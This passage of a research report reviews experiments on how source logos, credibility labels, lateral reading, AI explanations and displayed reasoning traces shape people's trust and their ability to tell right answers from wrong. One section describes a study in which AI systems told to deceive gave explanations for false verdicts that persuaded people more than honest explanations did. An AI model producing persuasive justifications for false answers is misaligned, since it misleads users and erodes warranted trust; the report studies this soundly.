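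Vaccari and colleagues varied the truth of a message and its apparent source. They showed each of 2,580 British WhatsApp users one mock message about climate change or voter identification laws. One false message claimed that a natural cycle of the Sun would cool the Earth by 2°C this century, while the true version put the cooling at 0.1° to 0.2°. Half the messages named no source. The others carried the BBC News logo, the BBC's web address and a link. People rated the message from 0 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true).

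| Apparent source | True message | False message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.840 | 1.649 | 0.191 |
| BBC News | 2.012 | 1.887 | 0.125 |
| Change | +0.172 | +0.238 | −0.066 |

The BBC's name raised belief in both true and false messages. The rise was larger for false ones, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). The overall rise was also small, at about 0.2 points, or less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Average ratings are an imperfect measure of how well people tell true from false, as Higham and his co-authors showed, but nothing here suggests that the logo helped them do so.

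The logo couldn't have helped people tell true messages from false ones, because the researchers added it without regard to whether the messages were true. Forgers also use logos this way. In 2018, a fictional video about nuclear war between Russia and NATO spread on WhatsApp without the disclaimers that had accompanied it on YouTube. It convincingly imitated the BBC's logo and studio, and the BBC had to issue a clarification.

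The BBC's name also made people less likely to say they would ask the sender for more information, with the average falling from 1.78 to 1.55 on a scale from 0 to 4. O'Neill thinks people come to place their trust well by asking such questions. A display that discourages them can do harm even when the message is true, because readers get less practice at finding things out.

Believing more of the news can still help people who are too suspicious of it. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that people generally rate true news as more accurate than false news, and are better at recognizing false news as false than true news as true. But any benefit from the BBC's name depends on few people forging it, and forgers have more to gain from copying a logo when trust in it is higher.

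An AI label can also reduce belief in true and false news alike. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* tested 16 headlines, half of them true and half false, and found that the label made people doubt headlines even when they were true or a human had written them. A newsroom that discloses its use of AI may therefore lose credibility even when its work is accurate.

### Information that differs between good and bad stories

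Results look better when the added information varies with the quality of the outlet or the story. In *Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) collected popular articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites each day and sent them to participants within 48 hours of publication. Six professional fact-checkers judged whether each article was true. Some participants saw the article on its real website, while others saw the text without its source.

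Seeing the source made people 7 percentage points less likely to rate an article from a low-quality site as true and 4.3 points more likely to rate a mainstream article as true. The effect therefore depended on the quality of the source. When people saw only the headline and opening lines, the source still lowered belief in low-quality articles by 6 points but had no significant effect on mainstream ones. Aslett and colleagues suspect that the website offers strong clues, such as its design and advertisements. This might explain why some earlier experiments, which showed only a publisher's name or logo, found no effect.

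People who read the full article instead of only its opening were also 8.9 points more likely to agree with the fact-checkers when they didn't know the source, and 5.9 points more likely when they did. So more material can improve judgement, at least when weak stories contain visible signs of weakness.

*Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment* tested badges about a source's credibility. The badges lowered belief in false claims and raised belief in true ones. Belief in true claims rose by 0.29 standard deviations when the badge appeared alone and by 0.65 when it appeared with a message about social norms.

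All these cues describe the publisher, so they help only as far as the publisher's reputation matches the truth of the particular story. Low-quality sites sometimes publish true stories, and the site's name will make readers trust those stories less too. Similarly, an AI's track record helps only as far as it matches the accuracy of the particular answer.

To test information about the story itself, Keith Norambuena and colleagues had professional journalists turn a news story about a concert venue that required proof of COVID-19 vaccination into a poor piece of reporting. One panel, which participants believed an algorithm had produced, appeared beside the text and showed which of the basic questions (who, what, when, where, why and how) the story left unanswered. Another panel showed that the author specialized in politics, had spent an unknown number of years in journalism and had published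 in biased outlets. In the larger of two experiments, with 325 adults, people who saw no panels rated the story's credibility 3.41 out of 5. The rating was 2.75 with the panel about the story, 2.54 with the panel about the author, and 2.75 with both.

These drops are about one standard deviation, far larger than any effect of the process boxes. But they overstate the effect on ordinary readers, because the analysis left out people who never opened the panels, and those people rated the story about as highly as the group without panels did.

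The story was true but incomplete and thinly attributed, so readers were right to think less of its completeness, one of the four qualities in the rating. But if they also became less willing to believe its facts, the panels misled them. The experiment didn't include a well-reported version of the story, so it can't show whether people were responding to real weaknesses or simply to anything in red. The researchers warn that someone could use misleading panels to discredit good reporting.

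It also matters that the criticism came from an outsider, because a newsroom chooses what goes into its own process box, and few would add one to say that the reporter had no background in the subject.

### Quality labels in everyday use

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, shows its ratings through a browser extension. Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, tested such labels in people's real social media feeds and search results. Their randomized experiment combined surveys of 3,337 people with browsing records from 968 of them.

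After three weeks, the researchers detected no average change in how much low-quality news people read. The results also ruled out even small average effects of the labels on people's belief in popular misinformation about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. There was suggestive evidence that the people who had consumed the most misinformation moved towards better sources.

This is consistent with the badge results. In the badge experiment, people were shown a claim and asked a question about it. Someone scrolling through a feed has no such task and may rarely see a site with a bad rating. A label can therefore improve judgement among people who use it and still change very little in practice.

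### Seeing sources and checking them

Links are the closest thing in journalism to an AI's citations. In principle, they let readers check a claim for themselves, but any site can add them. The University of Florida's *Untrustworthy hyperlinks on news sites are adding to the misinformation crisis* (2024), a study of how suspicious websites use hyperlinks, suggests that these links may help false information spread. When a source is anonymous, readers can't look the person up and must rely on the newsroom's description.

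In *Lateral Reading* (2017), Stanford education researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew studied what good checking looks like by watching 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. In one task, participants compared an article from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States, with one from the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away from it. Both sites looked professional, and the names are easy to confuse.

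The historians and students tended to stay on the page, reading it closely and judging it by features such as its logo, layout, references and web address. Many of the students decided that the breakaway group's article was more reliable. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to look for what others had written about the organization, which Wineburg and McGrew call *lateral reading*. They reached better-supported conclusions in far less time.

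Historians evaluate sources for a living, so general ignorance or carelessness can't explain their difficulties. They focused on material that the site's owners controlled, and a list of references is part of that material until somebody checks it. The groups were small. Everyone also knew that the task was to evaluate websites, so ordinary readers probably check less than any of these people did.

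Aslett and colleagues encouraged some participants to search online before judging an article. This made them 7.1 percentage points more likely to rate true articles as true, but also 5.9 points more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. The result resembles the invented display A.

A separate paper in Nature, *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, examined the effect further. According to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*, 3,006 people rated recent news stories, and those encouraged to search online were 19% more likely to rate false claims as true. The researchers repeated the experiment and found the same effect.

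Searching online may raise belief in false articles partly because of what search engines return. When a false story is new, there may be few reliable pages about it, so a search can turn up mainly unreliable ones that repeat the claim. Political bias seems a less likely explanation. In the experiment by Aslett and colleagues, searching raised belief in false articles by 9 points among people whose politics matched the article's and by 12 points among people whose politics didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant.

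Searching can help fact-checkers and mislead other people, partly because they look for different things. The fact-checkers wanted to know who was behind a site, whereas someone who types in the claims of a false story is likely to find more copies of it. The fact-checkers also had years of practice at deciding which results to open. A reader who can't judge the results is still in the position of Goldman's novice.

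### Whether openness improves the reporting

Some editors accept that few readers look at their methods, but argue that publishing them exposes a newsroom to correction. Civio, a Spanish outlet that investigates public authorities, has published its full methods from the start. Its managing editor, Eva Belmonte, told the Reuters Institute that most readers never try to replicate the work, but Civio wanted to prove that it could be replicated. She said that Civio often makes mistakes, and when it does, readers can at least see how it reached its conclusion.

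The argument requires only a few careful readers. If one statistician finds an error in a published analysis and the newsroom corrects it, everyone who reads the story afterwards benefits. Reporters who expect such scrutiny may also take more care before they publish. In that case, a reader who sees that the data are available but never opens them could still have good reason to trust the story a little more.

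The Markup found that American internet providers offered slower service to poorer neighbourhoods for the same price, then published a guide so that people could investigate their own communities. Wei says that more than 5,000 people took part. Tangle, an American politics newsletter, prints corrections at the top of the next issue and keeps a running count. When its founder, Isaac Saul, spoke to the Reuters Institute, the count was 132 in 294 weeks, or nearly one a fortnight.

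These examples make the argument plausible, but they come from editors describing their own newsrooms and don't show that openness reduced errors. Tangle's count could reflect careless writing, unusually honest correction or an attentive audience, and nobody knows how many errors a less open Tangle would have made. In a better test, newsrooms would publish full methods for a random selection of their investigations, and independent checkers would count the errors in all the investigations, including those without published methods. If reporters knew in advance which stories would have their methods published, the test could also show whether they worked more carefully on those.

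The argument is also much stronger for data and documents than for a typical process box. An outsider can rerun a calculation and find it wrong, but can rarely disprove a newsroom's statement that it took steps to be fair. Readers can't tell just from seeing a methods page whether any expert has examined it, and a dishonest site can publish one and hope that no expert does.

This kind of scrutiny also requires many people to see the same text. Thousands of people can read the same investigation, and only one of them needs to find a mistake. An AI system usually generates its answer for one person, who may be the only one who ever has the chance to check it.

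## Why explanations persuade, and when they inform

A newsroom's process box and an AI's explanation both give people a reason to believe what they are told. People may weigh that reason, or they may just be reassured that there is one. Psychologists have tried to tell these responses apart by giving people reasons with no content.

### Reasons without content

The best-known attempt is *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), which studied 120 people who were about to use a copier at a New York university. An experimenter asked each person for permission to go first. Some people heard no reason, some heard "because I'm in a rush", and others heard "because I have to make copies". The last reason explains little, since everyone uses a copier to make copies, and the paper calls it *placebic* information. The favour counted as small if the experimenter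 had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table gives the share of people who agreed.

| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large | 24% | 24% | 42% |

An empty reason worked as well as a real one for small favours. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script of agreeing to a request that comes with a reason, and consider the reason's content only when agreeing would take some effort.

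The evidence for this is thin. Each of the small-favour groups had only 15 or 16 people, and one of the two experimenters knew the hypothesis. The statistician Andrew Gelman calculates in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) that the empty reason's 33-point effect on small favours has a standard error of 14 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 60 points. With small and large favours combined, 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason, 50% when given the empty one and 62.5% when given the real one.

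Folkes ran three more experiments at copiers (*Mindlessness or mindfulness*, 1984). Two of them included the original requests or similar ones, and neither reproduced the result, although the conditions were not identical. Langer's team replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the popular version, that almost any reason will persuade people.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the idea with software. They asked 30 people to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. A mock nutrition app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw empty explanations, such as one saying that the app needed the mother's details because the algorithm required them. The last ten saw real explanations, which described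 what the app calculated and how certain it was.

Of the 10 people who saw no explanations, 2 agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with 9 of the 10 who saw empty explanations and all 10 who saw real ones. Nobody in the first group chose the salad, while four people in each of the other two groups did.

The difference in trust is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in salad choices is less certain, because a split of none to four would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The design is also flawed, because one of the supposedly empty explanations promised that people would get the best result from the recommended meal, since the algorithm had calculated it. That promise has content even though the reason given for it doesn't, and all four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

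Other experiments have found that poor explanations can lower trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations lowered people's trust in a classifier that was right 97% of the time and did not change their trust in one that was nearly always wrong.

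Even plausible explanations can fail to persuade. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI's advice when it came with a plausible but bogus explanation than when it came with none. Because most people have opinions about songs, the explanation may have given them something to disagree with. Someone who asks a chatbot about drug interactions or tenancy law often has no such opinion.

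### The feeling of understanding

In 2008, the psychologist Deena Skolnick Weisberg and her colleagues showed people good and bad explanations of psychological findings. Some of the explanations included irrelevant statements about the brain. Non-experts found explanations with these statements more satisfying, especially when the explanations were bad.

*Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) examined why neuroscience makes explanations more appealing. In one study, 322 people found explanations more satisfying when they were longer and, independently of length, when they included neuroscience. In a second study, 255 people compared a good explanation with a bad one. They generally picked the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain.

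Pictures of brains seem to have much less effect. Michael and colleagues (2013) combined ten of their own experiments with data from an earlier one and concluded that a brain image has little or no influence on whether people agree with an article. Across 60 experiments on irrelevant neuroscience of all kinds, the average effect is mild. It is stronger for how satisfied people are and how well they think they have understood than for jury verdicts or how convincing people find a claim, so an explanation can please people without changing their minds.

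Part of the satisfaction may come from *processing fluency*, which is how easily people take something in. People tend to rate statements as more likely to be true if they have seen them before or if the print is easy to read. This is sometimes reasonable, because if most of what someone reads is true, a familiar claim is probably true too. But ease of reading doesn't help people judge whether a language model's answer is correct, because its wrong answers are as easy to read as its right ones.

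People are also poor judges of how much they understand. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out how each one worked. After trying, people lowered their ratings. They called this initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Chatbot users rarely face this test, because the chatbot supplies the explanation.

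The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, argues that the feeling of understanding can also make people stop thinking too early. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can't investigate everything thoroughly, so they need some quick way to decide that they have thought about a matter enough.
2. They often go by feeling. Confusion prompts them to carry on, and a sense of clarity prompts them to stop.
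3. A sense of clarity often accompanies real understanding, but it can also occur without it.
4. Anyone who can produce that sense without the understanding can get people to stop before they find the flaws.

Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories, which offer a simple explanation for every event, and bureaucratic scores, such as a single number for a country's quality of life. He points out that manipulators can produce clarity more easily because they don't have to be accurate.

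But nobody has to intend this effect. Nguyen compares it to an excellent pastry shop, which is a hostile environment for someone trying to eat healthily even though the baker means no harm. He also doesn't blame the people it misleads, because relying on a sense of clarity is a reasonable shortcut when time is limited. He presents the second step as a plausible hypothesis, supported mainly by how much it would explain. Nie (2024), in *The dark side of clarity*, suggests a more direct danger, which is that feeling that something is clear can sometimes compel belief.

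If Nguyen is right, a satisfying explanation could harm even people who would have noticed a mistake, because it would discourage them from looking. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of people checking facts with an AI's help, hints at this. Those who trusted the AI more used its explanations more and the underlying evidence less. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

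These correlations were modest, at 0.26 for explanations and −0.29 for evidence. They could also have arisen because people who already trusted the AI saw no need to check. To test Nguyen's hypothesis, an experimenter would have to vary how clear an explanation feels, keep its content the same, and count how many people open the evidence.

### When an AI explains its advice

By 2020, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in nearly all of these experiments, the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. In a nutrition experiment, for example, people were right 46% of the time alone and 74% with explained advice, while the AI was right 75% of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people accept its advice more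 often will improve their scores, and copying it every time would improve them further.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions that people and the AI answered about equally well. Their final experiments used three tasks, with around 100 people in each group. In two of the tasks, participants judged whether a beer or book review was mostly positive or negative, and the AI was right 84% of the time. In the third, they answered logic questions from the entrance test for American law schools, and the AI was right 65% of the time. The researchers recruited 1,626 participants in total.

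In each task, one group worked alone, a second saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and the others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's verdict, although some participants saw phrases that a researcher had picked out. For the law questions, it was an argument of a sentence or two. The researchers took the arguments for right answers from a test-preparation book and wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone and at similar length. Participants earned a bonus for each correct decision and learned after each review whether they had been right.

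When people judging beer reviews saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. Highlighting the AI's reasons as well did not raise accuracy, which was 88%. In the other two tasks, explanations also brought no significant improvement over showing just the AI's answer and confidence.

The average was flat because two opposite effects cancelled out. On beer reviews and law questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. A beer review has only two possible verdicts, so participants were right exactly when they accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice. In terms of the earlier invented example, both H and F went up.

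The AI was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong about 8. For the two effects to cancel out, acceptance of wrong advice (F) must have risen by about five times as many percentage points as acceptance of right advice (H). But an accuracy of 89% with confidence alone implies that people were already accepting at least 87% of right advice, so H had little room to rise. A simple shift towards acceptance could therefore produce much the same numbers, without explanations making people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

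Highlighting could mislead participants because some reviews opened with praise and ended in disappointment. If the AI wrongly judged such a review to be positive and highlighted the praise, a participant could agree with the highlighted sentence and never reach the ending. The explanation would contain no visible error, because the praise was in the review and did count towards the verdict. The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both verdicts when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with its doubtful advice less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

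Book reviews were an exception, because when the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. People working alone correctly judged most of the reviews that the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the people who judged book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered law questions.

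These results have limits. The participants were online workers, and experts might respond differently. Everyone who saw an explanation also saw a confidence figure, which most chatbots don't display, so the experiments measured what explanations add to that figure. The researchers also made the arguments for wrong answers to the law questions as polished as those for right ones, so readers couldn't use polish to tell them apart.

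Among the commenters who had seen explanations, only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. This is understandable for law questions, because checking an argument requires working through the question, and a reader who has done that no longer needs the argument.

### When checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefits. If checking an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without checking it. An explanation should reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

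They tested this by having 731 people solve mazes. Each maze had four exits, only one of which was reachable. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in early trials. Some participants also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

In the first study, the mazes were small (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or large (50 by 50). On small and medium mazes, the line made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On large mazes, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong answers. They were also more accurate overall, so they probably weren't just rejecting more answers, right or wrong.

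The second study kept the content of the explanation but made it harder to use. Participants saw the route as a list of moves, such as "left, up, right", instead of a line. On medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the line. In an exploratory analysis, they did no better than people who saw no explanation. The list contained all the information needed to catch the AI's mistake, but using it meant tracing the moves through the maze one by one.

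In a third, smaller study, the researchers made the mistakes obvious by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. A fourth study raised the pay for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents, and people accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate. Since the mazes were no easier, at least some of the overreliance at the lower rate must have been due to low effort rather than inability.

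Unlike the explanations of beer reviews and law questions, the lists of moves didn't make people more likely to accept the AI's answers. The researchers had tried to remove anything that might raise trust, for example by calling the answers "suggestions" and giving the AI no human features. The lists also didn't read like arguments. Chatbot explanations usually do, so they may be more persuasive even when they are just as tedious to check.

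The main weakness of these studies is that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, which the researchers guaranteed by drawing the line through a wall. The studies show that people will use an easy and decisive check if they have one, but not how often an AI's explanation provides one.

### What an explanation lets people verify

Fok and Weld, who both worked on the experiments with reviews and law questions, argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that showing an AI's reasoning seldom earns warranted trust. They say an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the answer. Most explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer.

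They checked whether 29 results from earlier experiments met a demanding standard: a person with an AI must do better than either would alone. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five cases, and all five met the standard. Of the other 24, 21 did not. The remaining three did, but in those cases people did about as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

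The pattern is striking, but it isn't an independent test, because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification. Such decisions are easier to make once the results are known. Their other classifications are debatable too. For example, they count a trivia experiment among the five successes, but Bansal and colleagues had listed it among the experiments in which the AI would have done better alone.

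The maze is the strongest example of the thesis. A person may have to explore dozens of dead ends to find a way through a large maze, but can check a highlighted route by following one line. Computer scientists use *certificate* to mean information that makes an answer quick to check, even when the answer was slow to find.

Even here, the line can confirm an answer but not refute it, because if it crosses a wall, another route might still lead to the same exit. A small change to the question can also make the line useless. If all the exits were reachable and the task was to name the nearest, a reader with one valid route would still have to find and measure the others.

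The divisor problem from the start of this report also has a certificate. The number 21 goes exactly 51 times into 1071 and 22 times into 462, and 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071 = 21. Any number that divides both 462 and 1071 must also divide that difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 21. A reader can confirm all this with a calculator. No such calculation exists for the wrong answer, 3, because any difference between multiples of 462 and 1071 is a multiple of 21.

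This certificate works without describing how the AI found the answer. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, it matters less whether an explanation faithfully describes the AI's reasoning than whether it lets someone verify the answer.

Explanations help much less with medical diagnosis. Suppose an AI reads a chest scan, reports lung cancer and highlights the area that most influenced its diagnosis. If the highlighted area lies outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to be suspicious. If it is a spot inside the lung, the doctor knows where to look but still has to decide whether the spot is cancer, which was the original question.

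Fok and Weld describe two ways in which such an explanation can fail. The AI may be wrong for a plausible reason, as when it highlights a harmless spot that looks like a tumour. It may also be right for a bad reason, as when it highlights a mark outside the lung of a patient who does have cancer. A doctor who rejects the diagnosis because of that explanation makes a mistake. To avoid the mistake, the doctor has to examine the scan from scratch, so the explanation saves no time. For predictions, such as whether the cancer will return after treatment, the scan may not contain the answer.

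Some medical claims are easy to check. If an AI advises against a drug because the patient's kidney function is below the limit on the drug's label, a doctor can look up both numbers in a minute. How easy the check is depends on the claim and who is checking it. Fok and Weld make a similar comparison between two highlighted passages. A sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to show where Albert Einstein was born, but a sentence from a film review isn't enough to show whether the reviewer liked the film, because the next sentence may contradict it.

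How much an explanation informs also depends on what the reader already knows. Psychologists who study group problem-solving have found that a member with the right answer can convince the others only if they know enough to recognize it as right. A patient who reads the advice about kidney function may not know which numbers on a blood test to check. An explanation that a specialist could check in a minute may do no more than impress Goldman's novice.

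Fok and Weld apply their thesis only to single decisions, but explanations can also help people judge a whole system. Bansal and colleagues mention a medical model whose inner workings experts could inspect. The experts found that it treated a history of asthma as lowering a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, and they suspected it had learned a misleading pattern from its data. Such a discovery can lead to warranted distrust of the model, even if it doesn't show whether any one prediction is wrong.

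### Explanations written by language models

Highlighted words and maze routes are very different from a chatbot's prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues showed people language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with the models' usual explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers.

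The models' probabilities matched their actual accuracy much better than people's estimates did. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. So the probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but people didn't get that information from the explanations.

Longer explanations also made people more confident, even though the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. This fits Weisberg and colleagues' findings on length and satisfaction. It matters because developers can control the length of a model's explanations.

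The overestimation may have shrunk since, because the same blind confidence looks better calibrated as models become more accurate. Greater accuracy doesn't remove the effect of length, because length had nothing to do with whether the answer was right.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and Groh (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, studied explanations that defend a false verdict. Their 1,192 participants each made 20 judgements about news headlines, with help from an AI that was sometimes deceptive. When the AI misclassified a headline and gave an explanation, people believed false headlines more, and true headlines less, than when it misclassified them without one. The deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than the accurate and honest ones.

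That last result suggests that explanations can make people less able to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, which is worse than making them accept more verdicts overall. Neither a habit of careful reflection nor people's level of trust in AI reliably protected them.

A model told to lie may write more persuasively than one that has made an honest mistake, so the effect may not be as large for ordinary errors. But a model that explains a mistaken answer after the fact resembles one that is lying in one respect, because it is arguing for a conclusion that is already fixed.

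People were better able to resist an explanation when its stated reason didn't logically support the verdict, because they found it less credible. Goldman's distinction between an argument's premises and the step from them to its conclusion may explain why. An attentive reader can often judge that step from the text alone, but a made-up statistic looks just like a real one. This is consistent with Fok and Weld's thesis, since people caught the kind of error they could check.

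Recent experiments disagree on whether explanations raise trust. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), explanations raised people's trust ratings whether they were given as rules, pictures or sentences. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a full explanation of a software agent's behaviour lowered trust compared with no explanation. Explanations of why the agent did one thing rather than another led to more trust than full ones did. The researchers suspect that a long or complicated explanation can put people off, so the benefit of length that Steyvers and colleagues found probably has a limit.

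*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system is and how much people trust it. The studies were mixed, and 17 of them focused on data governance and ethics. Even a precise correlation would not show whether people placed the extra trust in correct answers.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured both confidence and accuracy. Participants answered difficult questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation, and could revise their answers at each stage. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, but reading the explanation didn't improve it further (48.8%). Their confidence increased over the experiment.

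The test statistics imply that only about 27 people took part, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The researchers had told participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time. If it was that accurate on these questions, participants would have scored far better by accepting every answer unread, and the explanations did not help them recognize the correct answers they had rejected.

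## What happens when people are shown an AI's reasoning

Most of the explanations in these experiments came after the answer or separately from it. A reasoning trace comes before the answer, so it can give an attentive reader reasons to question the answer that a later justification leaves out. For example, the model may try two methods that give different results, or express doubt about a step and carry on anyway. But a long trace can also look like careful work, which may lead people to trust wrong answers more.

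Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 compared people who saw an AI's reasoning with people who saw only its answers. All three papers warn that displayed reasoning can raise trust without improving judgement, but the published numbers in one don't fit that warning very well.

### When people know something the AI doesn't

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience, and participants could study ten past decisions before choosing whom to hire. A formula determined the right decision from education, experience and a third score, for personality fit, which carried the most weight.

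For each candidate, people first decided alone, then saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. One group saw only a spinner labelled "AI is thinking" before the recommendation. A second group read one paragraph of reasoning, and a third group read three.

In the first 20 rounds, nobody saw the personality scores. In the next 20, participants saw the scores, and the researchers told them that the AI did not. Participants then had good reason to overrule the AI when, say, a candidate with little education had an excellent personality score.

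| Reasoning shown | Agreement with AI, first phase | Agreement with AI, second phase | Rise in accuracy between phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| One paragraph | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Three paragraphs | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

All three groups agreed with the AI less once they knew more than it did, but agreement fell less among the people who read its reasoning. The effect on agreement in the second phase was only about four points, but it was statistically significant for both one and three paragraphs of reasoning (p < 0.001 for each). Three paragraphs were no more persuasive than one.

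Agreement alone doesn't show whether people accepted more right recommendations or more wrong ones. The published figures do set some limits, at least if reasoning did not make people reject more wrong recommendations in the first phase. For the group that read three paragraphs:

1. In the first phase, reasoning raised agreement by 2.0 points. Even if all the extra agreement was with right recommendations, accuracy rose by no more than 2.0 points.
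2. Accuracy then rose by 3.2 points less between phases than it did without reasoning. So in the second phase, these people were at least 1.2 points less accurate than people who saw no reasoning.
3. Their agreement in the second phase was 4.4 points higher. For accuracy to be 1.2 points lower at the same time, at least 2.8 of those 4.4 points must have been agreement with wrong recommendations.

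So showing the reasoning probably did some harm in the second phase, although sampling error makes these bounds approximate. People may have become more willing to accept any recommendation, rather than worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. They probably accepted most of the right ones already, so a greater willingness to accept would mainly have led them to accept more wrong ones.

The study's design also gave participants little chance to do better. Many of the AI's mistakes happened because it didn't have the candidates' personality scores, and reasoning about education and experience can't reveal such mistakes. In the paper's example, the AI rejects a candidate because an earlier applicant with more education and the same experience wasn't hired. That comparison is reasonable whether or not the candidate's personality score should change the decision.

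Chen and colleagues also had a model rewrite Gemini's raw trace before participants saw it, turning it into three reasons that supported the final decision. The prompt asked for a first-person narrative that sounded as if the model was still working things out. The one-paragraph version had to end in an unambiguous decision, and the prompt ruled out wording such as "difficult to decide". Chen and colleagues note that raw reasoning naturally contains inconsistencies and signs of uncertainty. Those parts might have warned a reader, but participants saw something closer to a one-sided argument for the answer, written in the style of a trace.

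### Higher trust and the same scores

The experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, which found that summaries raised trust but not scores, also tested full traces. Its 559 participants each worked on ten problems modeled on the US law school entrance test. They had to ask a chatbot about each problem at least once and could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
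|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.586 | 0.587 | 0.562 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.296 | 0.342 |

The comparison between answers alone and summaries is the cleaner one because both groups used GPT-5. The summary group trusted the AI more. It also solved slightly fewer problems, but that difference is well within chance. The 95% interval for the effect of summaries on scores runs from about −0.37 to +0.22 problems, so an average benefit of more than a quarter of a problem is unlikely.

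However, the AI solved only five of the ten problems. If summaries had made people accept more of both its right and its wrong answers, the two effects would largely have cancelled out in the scores, as with the invented display A. So we can't tell from the scores whether the higher trust changed what people did.

People who saw full traces solved 0.72 fewer problems than people who saw only answers, a difference of about half a standard deviation. It's unclear how much of this difference the traces caused, because the two groups used different models. GPT-5 doesn't show its raw reasoning, so the group that saw traces used the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Fernandes and colleagues chose problems on which the two models scored equally, but the smaller model may have handled follow-up questions less well.

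The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the AI's answer. The researchers hoped this would make people think for themselves first, and they argue that it makes the lower scores more striking. They may be right, but anyone who didn't press the button also didn't directly see the five right answers.

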